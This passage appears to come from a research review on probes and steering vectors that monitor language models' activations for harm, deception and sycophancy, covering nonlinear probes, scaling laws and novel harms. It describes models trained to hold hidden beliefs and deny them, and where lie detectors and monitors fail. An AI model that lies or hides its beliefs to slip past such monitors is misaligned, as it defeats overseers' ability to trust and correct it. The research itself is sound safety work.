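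There is also evidence that different kinds of deception have something in common. *Rift* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to 48 reference activations, which makes different models comparable. Probes trained on one family of models and one format, such as role-play, had an average AUROC of 0.821 on another family and another format, such as a bluffing game. Transfer between languages held up after controlling for prompt length, but transfer between model families was less robust to the same control. The average AUROC is far above chance, though still much too low for a monitor, which would fit deception having a common component alongside others specific to each kind.

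If a concept does not lie along one direction, the simplest remedy is to run several linear probes and raise an alarm when any of them fires. This takes little computation, but the false alarms add up. Five independent probes, each with a 1% false positive rate, would together flag about 4.9% of honest cases. To keep the total at 1%, each probe would need a false positive rate of about 0.2%, which would lower its detection rate.

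Steering against deception is also difficult because the direction that best detects it may not be the best one for steering. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared methods in Llama-3.1-8B. For deception, logistic probes were better at detection, while difference-of-means vectors were better for steering. The pattern reversed for sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief. The best layer for steering was also sometimes much earlier than the best layer for detection.

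### Nonlinear probes

When no weighted sum will do, a probe can include products. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended the linear probe to a polynomial. With terms up to the second degree, its score is

s = w₀ + w·h + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·h)²

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Each further term measures the activation along a learned direction uᵣ, squares the result and multiplies it by a learned weight λᵣ. Squares are enough to produce products, because

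x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

Two squared terms therefore solve the four-point example. They also require far fewer weights. An activation with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million products of two entries, far too many to learn a separate weight for each from a modest dataset.

Oldfield and colleagues train the linear part first, freeze it, and then add terms of higher degree one at a time. The monitor can stop after the linear part if the result is clear and calculate the higher-degree terms only for uncertain cases. On WildGuardMix, a large set of harmful and harmless prompts, the polynomial improved accuracy over linear probes by up to 10% for particular kinds of harm in some of the four models tested. Typical gains were smaller, but a developer may care most about the kind of harm where the linear probe performs worst.

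Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used another nonlinear method, the recursive feature machine. It classifies a new activation by comparing it with the training examples, giving nearby ones more influence. The similarity between activations x and z is

K(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L)

where L sets how quickly influence fades with distance, and M is a table that determines how much each direction counts towards that distance. M begins by treating all directions equally. After the first round of training, the method measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in each direction, puts those sensitivities into M, and trains again. Directions that don't affect the prediction gradually stop affecting the distance.

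In the four-point example, the method would find that x₁ and x₂ matter equally and that any unrelated third number does not matter. It can thus find a set of relevant directions even when none of them is enough alone.

The measured gains over linear methods are mixed. The table shows each method's accuracy, in percent, at detecting hallucinations (made-up content) from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The exception is HaluEval-Wild, where the task is to classify a user's question as one of six kinds that are prone to cause hallucinations. Each method combined information from all layers.

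| Dataset | Recursive feature machine | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 93.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| HaluEval, general | 83.7 | 84.0 | 81.8 |
| FAVA | 68.4 | 66.1 | 61.4 |
| HaluEval-Wild | 64.5 | 63.7 | 66.7 |

On FAVA, the nonlinear method beat logistic regression by 7 points but linear regression by only 2.3. Results varied by about 4 points between random splits of the data. The choice between the two linear methods therefore mattered more than switching from linear regression to the nonlinear method. These concepts all seem fairly linear in this model, or their nonlinear part is too weak to learn from the available examples.

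Neither method removes the need for varied training data. A nonlinear probe can fit everything that a linear probe can, including the shortcuts. Wang and colleagues found that changing the type of classifier did not fix their probes' reliance on format and trigger words. Training on more styles and choosing better directions have improved the detection of deception more than these nonlinear probes have improved the detection of other harms, though nobody has compared the approaches on the same data.

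### Steering along a curve

Beaglehole and colleagues detect concepts nonlinearly but still steer by adding the same vector to every activation at a layer, which would fail on the four points. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that lets the change depend on the starting activation.

The method first maps each activation into a new space whose coordinates include products of its entries. In the four-point example, (x₁, x₂) might become (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂). Harmful and harmless texts now differ along the third coordinate, so their averages differ too, and the method moves the mapped activation along the line between those averages. It then converts the result back into an ordinary activation, but only approximately, because most points in the new space correspond to no activation. For instance, raising the third coordinate of (1, −1, −1)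 to 1 gives (1, −1, 1), which corresponds to no activation because the third coordinate is no longer the product of the first two. Finally, the method restores whatever part of the original activation the mapping left out.

Raval and colleagues compared this with difference-of-means steering in two small models. For the first four traits, the table gives the largest rise, in percentage points, in the probability that the model chooses an answer that shows the trait. For the others, it gives the rise in a language model's rating of the trait, out of 100. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction.

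| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B, linear | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Corrigible | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humorous | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rude | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excited | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sad | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

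Curved steering did better than linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons for multiple-choice behaviours. For tone in free-form answers, it did better in three, tied in one and did worse in four, sometimes by a wide margin. Its largest gain was on corrigibility in Phi-3.5-mini, where linear steering had hardly any effect. A linear vector from another layer might have done better, since the researchers used only one layer per model and Billa's experiments showed how much that choice can matter.

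Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to curvature in the activations. They estimated it by training networks to model where activations lie, then comparing the shortest path through that region with a straight line. However, their measure also lengthens paths through areas where the networks' outputs differ, so a long path can reflect sparse data as well as curvature. More direct support comes from the corrigibility data in Llama, where different clusters of activations needed different steering vectors. A single vector would have to be a compromise between them. Choosing a separate vector for each cluster might capture much of the benefit with less computation than converting every activation to the new space and back.

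### The objection to flexible probes

A flexible enough probe could compute a concept that the model never represents. Activations in early layers preserve most of the input text, so a large network that reads them is nearly a text monitor. If it detects deception, that may show only that the text contains enough evidence to infer it. This is why Hewitt and Liang compared probes on meaningless control tasks. Yoo and Skapars give the same warning about deception probes.

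If a probe is used only as an alarm, it doesn't matter much whether the model or the probe computes the concept, as long as the probe works on new cases and costs less to run than a text monitor. The distinction matters for steering and for the claim that the model itself has the concept.

Limiting the probe's flexibility partly answers that further question. The product x₁x₂ is a very simple function, so if a probe with one or two squared terms succeeds on unfamiliar cases, the model had already done nearly all the computation. If accuracy keeps rising as the probe gains thousands of terms, the probe is probably doing more of the computation itself. Oldfield and colleagues cite a proposal to judge accuracy relative to a probe's complexity, and their polynomial makes this easy because it gives a separate score at each degree.

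Even someone who only wants a probe to flag deception may need to know what it detects. The same false sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the model represents as true. A probe that tracks whether the sentence is actually false will flag both. One way to check is to compare two sets of false answers: those to questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie, and those to questions that it consistently gets wrong. A deception probe should score the first set higher, while a probe that tracks only factual accuracy should score both about the same.

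## How concept representations change with model size

Most of the experiments described so far used models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, while the largest open models now have about a trillion. If models represent concepts more clearly as they grow, some harmful concepts that smaller models encode weakly will become readable without any special effort. Otherwise, these concepts will remain hard to read even in the most capable models. So far, most concepts seem easier to read in larger models, but studies disagree on whether steering works better or worse as models grow.

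### Measuring the trend

The most thorough study of reading concepts is Wu and Wei's *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They first tried 26 public safety datasets, but these suited the question poorly. On the 14 where they could run the comparison, a classifier based only on which words occur reached an AUROC of at least 0.70. On seven of these, a probe trained on just 32 examples reached 0.90, leaving larger models little room to improve.

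They therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, each with up to a million labelled training examples. In each pair in the truth dataset, one statement gives a fact, such as the military branch a person served in, and the other swaps in an answer true of somebody else. The sycophancy dataset turns these statements into conversations in which an assistant agrees with a user's true or false claim. The general harm dataset matches each harmful request with a harmless one that shares many of its words. For example, a question about printing passable "twenty pound" notes at home becomes one about "stage money". The jailbreak dataset puts such requests inside text that pushes a model to comply, and the prompt injection dataset puts them inside material that an AI agent reads.

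In the policy violation dataset, both examples in a pair show the same content next to different rules, and the content breaks only one of the rules. A probe that detects only how harmful the content is would therefore score no better than guessing.

Wu and Wei trained two types of linear probe on 20 base models from five families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models have learned to predict text but have not been further trained as assistants. One type of probe read the last token at a single layer. The other read every token at every layer, following the design that Cunningham and colleagues used in Anthropic's safeguard.

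### Two laws for probe error

Wu and Wei measured error as E = 1 − AUROC, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With a million labels, the error of the all-layer probe fell with model size as

E(N) = A·N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. A is the predicted error at one billion parameters, and α sets how quickly the error falls. For truth in the Qwen2.5 family, A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Doubling the size of the model multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86. Halving the error takes a model about 23 times as large.

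A second law adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N))·B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. As the number of labels grows, the fraction shrinks towards 0 and the error approaches E(N), the lowest error a probe can reach on a model of that size. The error is halfway between 0.5 and E(N) when D = B/√N, so a probe on a model four times as large needs half as many labels to reach its halfway point. For the truth dataset, B = 3,400.

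Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 100 labels. The lowest error is 0.15 / 7^0.22, or about 0.098. D√N is 100 × 2.65 = 265, so the fraction is 3,400 / 3,665, or 0.93. The predicted error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.93 = 0.47, which is an AUROC of 0.53. The same calculation gives these predictions:

| Labels | AUROC, 7 billion parameters | AUROC, 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
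| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Model size helps most in the middle of this range of label counts. With 100 labels, both probes are close to chance, and with a million, the smaller model's probe is nearly as accurate as the larger model's.

The table covers one task, one model family and one type of probe, and even there the law is only approximate. Its predictions typically differ from the measured error by 0.03, and the largest difference was 0.115. The law predicts that the 7-billion-parameter model needs about 3,800 labels to reach an AUROC of 0.80, but it needed 6,200. The 72-billion-parameter model needed 480, compared with a prediction of about 850. The larger model's advantage was therefore bigger than the law predicts.

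The simpler last-token probe needs far fewer labels than the all-layer probe. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it got halfway to its lowest error with 99 labels, while the all-layer probe needed 2,132. In the largest model, the figures were 15 and 243. The all-layer probe needs more labels because it has many more weights to learn, but by the time both probes had about 32,000 labels, it had the lower error in all seven Qwen2.5 models. The first row of the table may therefore not show the best possible result for a developer with only a hundred examples of a harm.

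Even the results in the bottom row would be disappointing for a probe used as an alarm. If the scores for positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 catches about 30% of positive cases at a 1% false positive rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.94 catches about 45%.

Still, the laws have some predictive value. When Wu and Wei fitted the size law to a family's smaller models, it predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. In a harder test, they fitted it to only the three smallest Qwen2.5 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, and predicted the errors of the models with 32 and 72 billion. The predictions were within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% when they assumed that the error would stay the same as at 3 billion.

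### Differences between concepts

The error fell with size for all six tasks in all five families, but at very different rates. This table shows the all-layer probe's results in Qwen2.5, with the number of labels it needed to reach an AUROC of 0.90:

| Dataset | Fall in lowest error per doubling of size | Labels, 0.5 billion | Labels, 7 billion | Labels, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 25% | 560,000 | 920 | 120 |
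| Sycophancy | 25% | not reached | 3,000 | 780 |
| Truth | 14% | not reached | not reached | 2,900 |
| Jailbreak | 13% | not reached | not reached | 20,000 |
| Prompt injection | 12% | not reached | 8,200 | 1,300 |
| Policy violation | 11% | not reached | 220,000 | 88,000 |

As models grow, detecting that content is harmful thus becomes easy fairly quickly, while identifying which rule it breaks remains difficult. In Gemma 4, doubling the model's size lowered the error on policy violation by only about 3%. Similarly, in low-resource languages, a coarse signal of harm carried over better than fine distinctions did. The small improvement in Gemma 4 may instead be due to noisy labels, since a model of any size cannot learn to predict random labelling mistakes. The policy labels mix human votes, listed categories and language models' verdicts, and Wu and Wei suspect that they are noisier than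 the other labels.

The general harm results may also be somewhat inflated. A language model wrote the pairs, and although Wu and Wei tracked words that kept appearing on one side, they could not remove every imbalance. Of about 520,000 pairs, 7,377 more had "never" only in the harmful request than had it only in the harmless one. An automated check also flagged the labels of about 5% of pairs as doubtful, and those pairs stayed in the dataset.

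The truth results are hard to interpret for a different reason. The statements include obscure facts, and a larger model knows more of them, so its probe could improve without the model having a clearer concept of truth. The sycophancy dataset offers a partial check, because Wu and Wei kept only facts that an assistant with half a billion parameters judged correctly. Probe error on these facts fell with size even faster than on the full set, so extra knowledge probably isn't the whole explanation. However, the small assistant must have judged some of the facts correctly by luck, without knowing them.

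The effect of size also differs between model families. Doubling a model's size lowered the error on truth by 24% in Qwen3.5 but by only 7% in Ministral 3. Some of this variation may come from comparing too few sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. The lowest value would mean that probes get slightly worse with size. The estimates settled only once the largest model had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

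### Why larger models might be easier to read

Superposition may be one reason, because longer activations leave more room between directions, so concepts should interfere less. Activations have 896 entries in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 8,192 in the largest. Wu and Wei found that activation length predicted probe error about as well as parameter count did, but the two grow together, so we can't tell from this which of them matters.

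Training also improves the representation at a fixed model size. Wu and Wei probed versions of OLMo-3-7B saved during training, using the last-token probe and a million labels. The error on truth was 0.286 after 10,000 training steps, 0.151 at the end of the main stage and 0.111 in the released model. An older family, Qwen1.5, did worse than every other family at similar sizes. Parameter count is therefore a rough guide to how well a model represents a concept, and a small recent model can be easier to read than a larger old one.

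It is an even rougher guide for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, had an error of 0.044. The law for ordinary Qwen3.5 models gives an error of 0.028 for 35 billion parameters and 0.089 for 3 billion.

### From base models to deployed ones

Companies deploy models that have been further trained as assistants, which could change the representations that the laws describe. In Qwen2.5, this training seems to have helped. At all seven sizes, the last-token probe's error on truth with 100,000 labels was 60% to 87% as high in the assistant version as in the base model. Wu and Wei did not test this with the all-layer probe or on the other five datasets.

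A probe may even keep working after the extra training without being refitted. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests, trained on base models from four families, had similar AUROCs on two successors of each model. The direction for harmfulness had turned by up to 35°. Even at 35°, a probe along the old direction would still pick up 82% of the signal, since the cosine of 35° is 0.82. However, thresholds set on one dataset did not suit another, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

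That last result concerns the most important assumption behind the laws, that the monitor will be used on cases like the ones it trained on. In the general harm dataset, the test pairs are new, but they come from the same sources and the same writing process as the training pairs. The truth dataset is somewhat stricter because it holds back whole relations, so a probe might train on birthplaces and be tested on marriages, but every statement still has the same short form. A developer cannot predict from a low error on these tests how well the probe would do on a different kind of harm.

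There is little sign that increasing model size alone solves this problem. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found that deception probes for Gemma 3 models failed when moved from one domain to another. Kumar studied Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

### Deception in larger models

In *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*, Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) studied probes that detect when a model produces something it "knows" is wrong. Across 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters, AUROC rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in size. That is close to Wu and Wei's law for truth, which predicts a rise from 0.90 to 0.94 between 7 and 72 billion parameters when labels are plentiful.

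They also found that the direction for deception turns gradually from layer to layer, and that the best layer to probe varies between models and tasks. A probe on one layer can therefore fail badly on a task where a combination of probes from several layers succeeds. Combining probes raised AUROC by 29% on a test about insider trading and by 78%, to 0.91, on one called Harm-Pressure Knowledge. If the 78% is a relative gain, the single-layer probe had scored about 0.51, barely better than chance. Researchers who fix one layer in advance could easily mistake the effect of a badly chosen layer for a missing concept or a trend with model size.

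*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, covers the widest range of models. It tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions under instructions that encouraged it to be honest or to lie, and the study used only questions that the model answered correctly under neutral instructions. The study compared models by their scores on a general index of capability, not by parameter count. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

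Only two of those detectors were activation probes. A third used the probabilities of the model's replies to unrelated yes-or-no questions posed after its answer. The last was a separate language model that read the subject model's written reasoning and answer. This text-only detector also improved, so part of the trend may come from how capable models lie when told to, rather than from clearer internal representations.

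#### Models trained to hide what they believe

Lying when instructed to may differ from lying that a model has learned in training. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models, each with 27 billion parameters, to act on a hidden belief or habit and deny it when asked. One model believed its user was a woman. It used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentences into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender. The researchers kept only answers where the written reasoning showed the belief.

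The table gives median results for the detectors that did not read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
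| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies, although its classifications were barely better than guessing. The probe had kept much of its signal, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

Training also did not cause every failure. When Cooney and colleagues used instructions instead of training to produce the same secret about the user's gender, that probe and the unrelated questions again did about as well as guessing. Evidently they could not detect this kind of lie, however it arose. The probe on the answer to "did you lie?" scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so training probably did cause that probe's failure.

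The language model that read the written reasoning did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an unfair advantage because the researchers had selected answers whose reasoning revealed the belief.

All 13 trained models were the same size and came from two closely related releases, so it is still unknown whether hidden beliefs get easier to detect as models grow. The encouraging trend applies only to lies that models were instructed to tell.

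Cooney and colleagues also revised two results mentioned earlier. They found a discrepancy in the code Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released for setting their probe's threshold. With the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate, compared with the original figures of 95% or more. They found unreliable labels in the Harm-Pressure data too, which makes the 78% gain from combining layers less certain.

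*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a project at the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests that larger models respond better to preference training that uses a lie detector. With a detector that flagged 99% of deceptive responses, the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. Because the comparison held the detector's success rate fixed, it does not test whether deception is easier to detect in larger models.

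### Concepts that barely improve

Some concepts hardly become more readable as models grow. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict how hard a problem is. The difficulty ratings came from human performance for competition mathematics and programming problems, and from other language models' success rates for a set of school mathematics problems.

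They scored each probe by the rank correlation ρ between predicted and actual difficulty, and fitted a law of the same form as Wu and Wei's:

1 − ρ = C·N^(−α)

Here C is a constant. The exponent α was 0.066 for programming, 0.045 for competition mathematics and 0.020 for the problems rated by language models. Doubling a model's size therefore closed about 4.5%, 3% and 1.4% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, respectively. The best probe reached a correlation of 0.88 for competition mathematics but only 0.58 for the problems rated by language models.

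These slow trends also fit the data loosely. Model size explained 40% of the variation in the gap for competition mathematics and 12% for the problems rated by language models. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one on all three sets.

Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that models represent how hard a problem is for people, but not how hard it is for other language models. This is plausible because people write about what they find hard. But ratings based on language models' attempts may be noisier, which would also produce the weak trend. The two sets of mathematics problems also differ in level, as well as in who rated them.

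A concept can also become harder to read as a model becomes more capable. Lugoloobi and Russell followed one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, through reinforcement learning that improved its mathematics. Probes for human-rated difficulty held steady or improved, but probes for difficulty as rated by language models got worse in many layers, by up to 50%. This was a single training run, but it is a reason to retest a monitor after every round of training.

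### Steering larger models

Steering could become more effective as models grow, if clearer concepts make cleaner vectors, or less effective, because larger models have more layers that can undo the change. Some evidence supports each possibility. In Pythia, a family of small open models, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 as model size increased.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found the opposite. They steered the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters towards or away from refusing harmful requests, trying one layer at a time, and recorded how much the models' choice between a refusal and a harmful answer changed. The largest effect shrank with size, and they summarised it with the curve

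y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives 0.21 at 7 billion, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion. Nearly all of the decline happens between the two smaller models, and the curve is almost flat over the fivefold increase that follows. With three constants and only three models, the curve can also fit almost any decline, so the fit adds nothing to the three measurements.

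Ali and colleagues suspect that the extra layers of larger models weaken the vector's effect. In all three models, they found that steering away from refusal worked much better than steering towards it, perhaps because safety training had already pushed refusals close to the maximum. They studied only refusal and warn that other behaviours may differ.

#### The problem of comparable strengths

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, August 2026) showed how easily such trends can come from the method. Activations differ in length between models, so adding a vector of the same length steers some models harder than others. A vector of length 10 moves an activation of length 40 by 25% of its length, but an activation of length 80 by only 12.5%. In the Qwen3 models studied, the standard method moved activations by 12% to 27% of their length, with no clear relation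 to model size.

They first used the standard method to steer Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as "Paris". The effect appeared to grow steadily with size. They then made the strengths comparable by setting

h' = h + c·‖h‖·(v / ‖v‖)

where ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the activation and the steering vector. This moves every activation by the same fraction c of its own length. They also chose the layer and strength for each model using a separate group of concepts, and measured how much steering raised the probability of "Paris" relative to an alternative such as "Tokyo".

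With these changes, steering still worked at every size, but the trend was no longer statistically significant. The effect, measured as a change in log-probability, rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The interval includes both zero and a substantial improvement, so the experiment is too small to establish that size makes no difference. A rise of 0.31 per doubling would add up to about 1.4 between the smallest and largest models, or roughly a fourfold increase in the odds of "Paris" over "Tokyo".

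The apparent growth depended on unequal strengths, on using one fixed layer and strength, and on measuring only the target word's probability. Correcting any one of these made the trend statistically insignificant. One check used the better measure of the effect but left the strengths uncorrected, and its interval of −0.02 to +0.62 only just included zero.

Wu and colleagues point out that the same flaw could create a false decline. This casts doubt on the Llama 2 result, because Ali and colleagues did not set their steering strengths as a fraction of activation length. Nobody has repeated their experiment with comparable strengths, so the decline could still be real.

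Steering still works in larger models. Its effect was well above zero in all five tested models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, ranging from 4.5 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B. A model's family may therefore matter more than its size, although the search for the best layer and steering strength was coarser for these models.

Someone moving a steering safeguard to a larger model therefore has to choose the layer and strength again, and should express the strength as a fraction of activation length. It is also uncertain how much these results apply to harm-related concepts such as "harmful" and "deceptive", because these are abstract, and abstract ideas were harder to steer towards than cities, people and objects.

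## How monitors and steering handle harms new to the model

Suppose a payment app launches after a model's training ends. Fraudsters use it to send strangers small gifts of money, and people who accept one lose their savings. Victims start calling the trick "lanterning", and a user asks the model to help with it.

The model has no direction for lanterning, so a safeguard can work only if the request activates a direction for a concept the model already represents, such as harmfulness in general, an intent to deceive, or a familiar ingredient like stolen passwords. Whether it does depends on what is new about the fraud.

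### Four kinds of newness

Lanterning may be only a new name for a familiar harm. If the gift comes with a fake bank message asking for a password, it is ordinary phishing. A fraud probe should respond to a request that spells out these steps, but it may have nothing to detect if the request contains only the word "lanterning".

Slang gives some idea of how much a new name matters. In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but have acquired a toxic meaning, such as "open the box" for exposing someone's private information. They sorted the terms by whether Qwen2.5-7B knew them, then asked several models to judge sentences that used them. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 71% of the toxic sentences with terms it knew and 52% of those with terms it didn't. The gap may be no larger because the rest of a sentence often reveals the hostility.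 Five commercial moderation services flagged between 0% and 26% of all the toxic sentences.

These were text monitors, not probes. Also, a term unfamiliar to Qwen2.5-7B may not be newer than its training data. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 80% on both groups, so a term that is unfamiliar to one model can be familiar to another.

Lanterning may instead combine familiar steps. The gift is genuine, but a week later someone imitating a grandchild's voice asks for the money back through a refund form that exposes the victim's account. A linear probe can detect such a combination in principle. If each step counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, weights of 1, 1 and 1 with b = −2.5 give a positive score only when all three are present. But an existing probe was trained on examples where gifts, family calls and refund forms were mostly innocent, so its weights on them may be close to zero. In that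 case, it would flag the scam only if the model already represented the combination as fraud, or if one step, such as the voice imitation, was suspicious enough alone.

A practice may also be old but only recently judged harmful. Suppose the gift's small print signs people up for an expensive subscription. Marketing blogs recommended this when the model's training text was being written, and regulators banned it a year later. The model has a clear concept of the practice but associates it with business advice, so a general harm probe may give it a low score. A direction for intent to deceive might respond if the user mentions hiding the terms, but not if the user sincerely believes the offer is normal marketing. This should be among the easiest of the four versions to fix, because a developer can train a new probe on a concept the model already has.

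In the hardest version, the model has no concept of the harm. Accepting the gift gives the sender a claim on everything the recipient later earns through the app, under a type of contract that no earlier payment system allowed. A request to "persuade pensioners to accept" might raise a harm score slightly, but so might a request about a harmless gift. If the user asks only for the code that creates the contract, the request contains no familiar sign of harm.

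The deception probes described earlier would probably not help much in these cases, because researchers mostly trained them to detect a model misleading its user, not a user planning to mislead someone else.

There is more reason to hope that a model's representation of general harmfulness would respond to a new harm, because Shah and colleagues found that probes for 55 kinds of harm shared one dominant direction. Their probe for employment scams also illustrates detection through a familiar ingredient. On a test prompt they wrote themselves, it responded most strongly to phrases such as "client files" and "confidential company databases". A scam that needs no files or databases would have to be detected some other way.

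### New to the model or only to the safeguard

A harm can be familiar to a model but missing from the examples a developer used to build the safeguard. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a text monitor, trained on about 200,000 records, that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, harmful traffic got past it in three categories that Sangfor had not addressed: help with gambling, misinformation about physical harm, and misinformation about territorial sovereignty. These harms are not new, so the language model underneath the monitor very probably had the relevant concepts already, and Sangfor needed only new training examples.

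Most experiments on "unseen" harms test this milder kind of newness, and many test an even milder kind, because researchers usually leave out a dataset rather than a type of harm. David and Fomin, for instance, tested every probe on a benchmark it had not been trained on, but the benchmarks used for training may well have contained requests about the same harms. They did find one sign that narrow preparation transfers poorly. The instruction they appended to each request worked less well on other types of request when they tailored it to one benchmark, so they recommend keeping it broad.

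A stricter test would exclude fraud examples from all the probe's training sets and from the data used to set the threshold, then test the probe on fraud requests and similar legitimate ones. Even this would provide little evidence about harms new to the model, because the model's own training data would still have included text about fraud.

Testing for newness to a model requires material it cannot have learned, such as recent events. Research listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, found that probes could distinguish events after a model's training from earlier ones with 90% accuracy. Activations can therefore indicate that an event is unfamiliar, but most unfamiliar events are harmless.

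Another option is to invent things. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) generates names by breaking real ones into short runs of letters and recombining them according to how often one run follows another, which produces statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago". *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates such inventions from fictional places and drugs, which a model may well have read about. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checks its invented names against databases and web searches, but still treats them as unfamiliar rather than proven absent from the training data.

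This technique could produce test cases for harm probes, but only for the easier kinds of new harm. A model trained without any mention of the invented city "Staakess" still has the concept of a city. An invented poison would also be a new name for a concept the model already has. Inventing a harm the model has no concept of is much harder, because the researcher has to describe it in words from the model's training data.

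### Transfer between cybercrime, physical harm and toxicity

The closest thing in this research to a test on a held-out harm category is a steering experiment. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares three steering methods with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which retrains the model. All four methods used the same pairs of safe and unsafe answers.

The simplest steering method, contrastive steering, adds a difference-of-means vector to the model's activations. Probe-based steering adds the weight vector of a linear probe. Flow steering trains a small network to compute which way to move an activation, then moves it in three steps. The change therefore depends on the starting activation, as in Curveball Steering.

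With 5,406 pairs covering many harms, DPO was the strongest of the four methods. The researchers tested three models on harmful requests with added wording designed to discourage refusals. Without protection, the models gave useful help with an average of 28.8% of these requests. DPO reduced this to 1.7% and flow steering to 19.8%, while the other two methods left it at about 29%.

To study transfer, Guan and colleagues trained each safeguard on one category and tested it on the others. They used 1,500 pairs each for physical harm and toxicity, but could find only 787 for cybercrime. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B helped with, averaged over three training runs:

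| Method | Tested on | No safeguard | Trained on cybercrime | Trained on physical harm | Trained on toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Cybercrime | 61.2 | 42.3 | 24.9 | 35.8 |
| DPO | Physical harm | 40.0 | 21.8 | 15.6 | 16.0 |
| DPO | Toxicity | 13.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Flow | Cybercrime | 61.2 | 46.8 | 47.8 | 60.2 |
| Flow | Physical harm | 40.0 | 29.8 | 28.4 | 36.9 |
| Flow | Toxicity | 13.3 | 12.4 | 9.3 | 8.4 |

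DPO transferred well. Training on toxicity protected against physical harm almost as effectively as training on physical harm did. Flow steering was less consistent, and training it on toxicity barely changed its results on cybercrime. Its scores also varied by about 4.5 points between runs, so the smaller differences in the table are unreliable. These figures cover only harmful requests, so some of the transfer could come from models becoming more likely to refuse any request.

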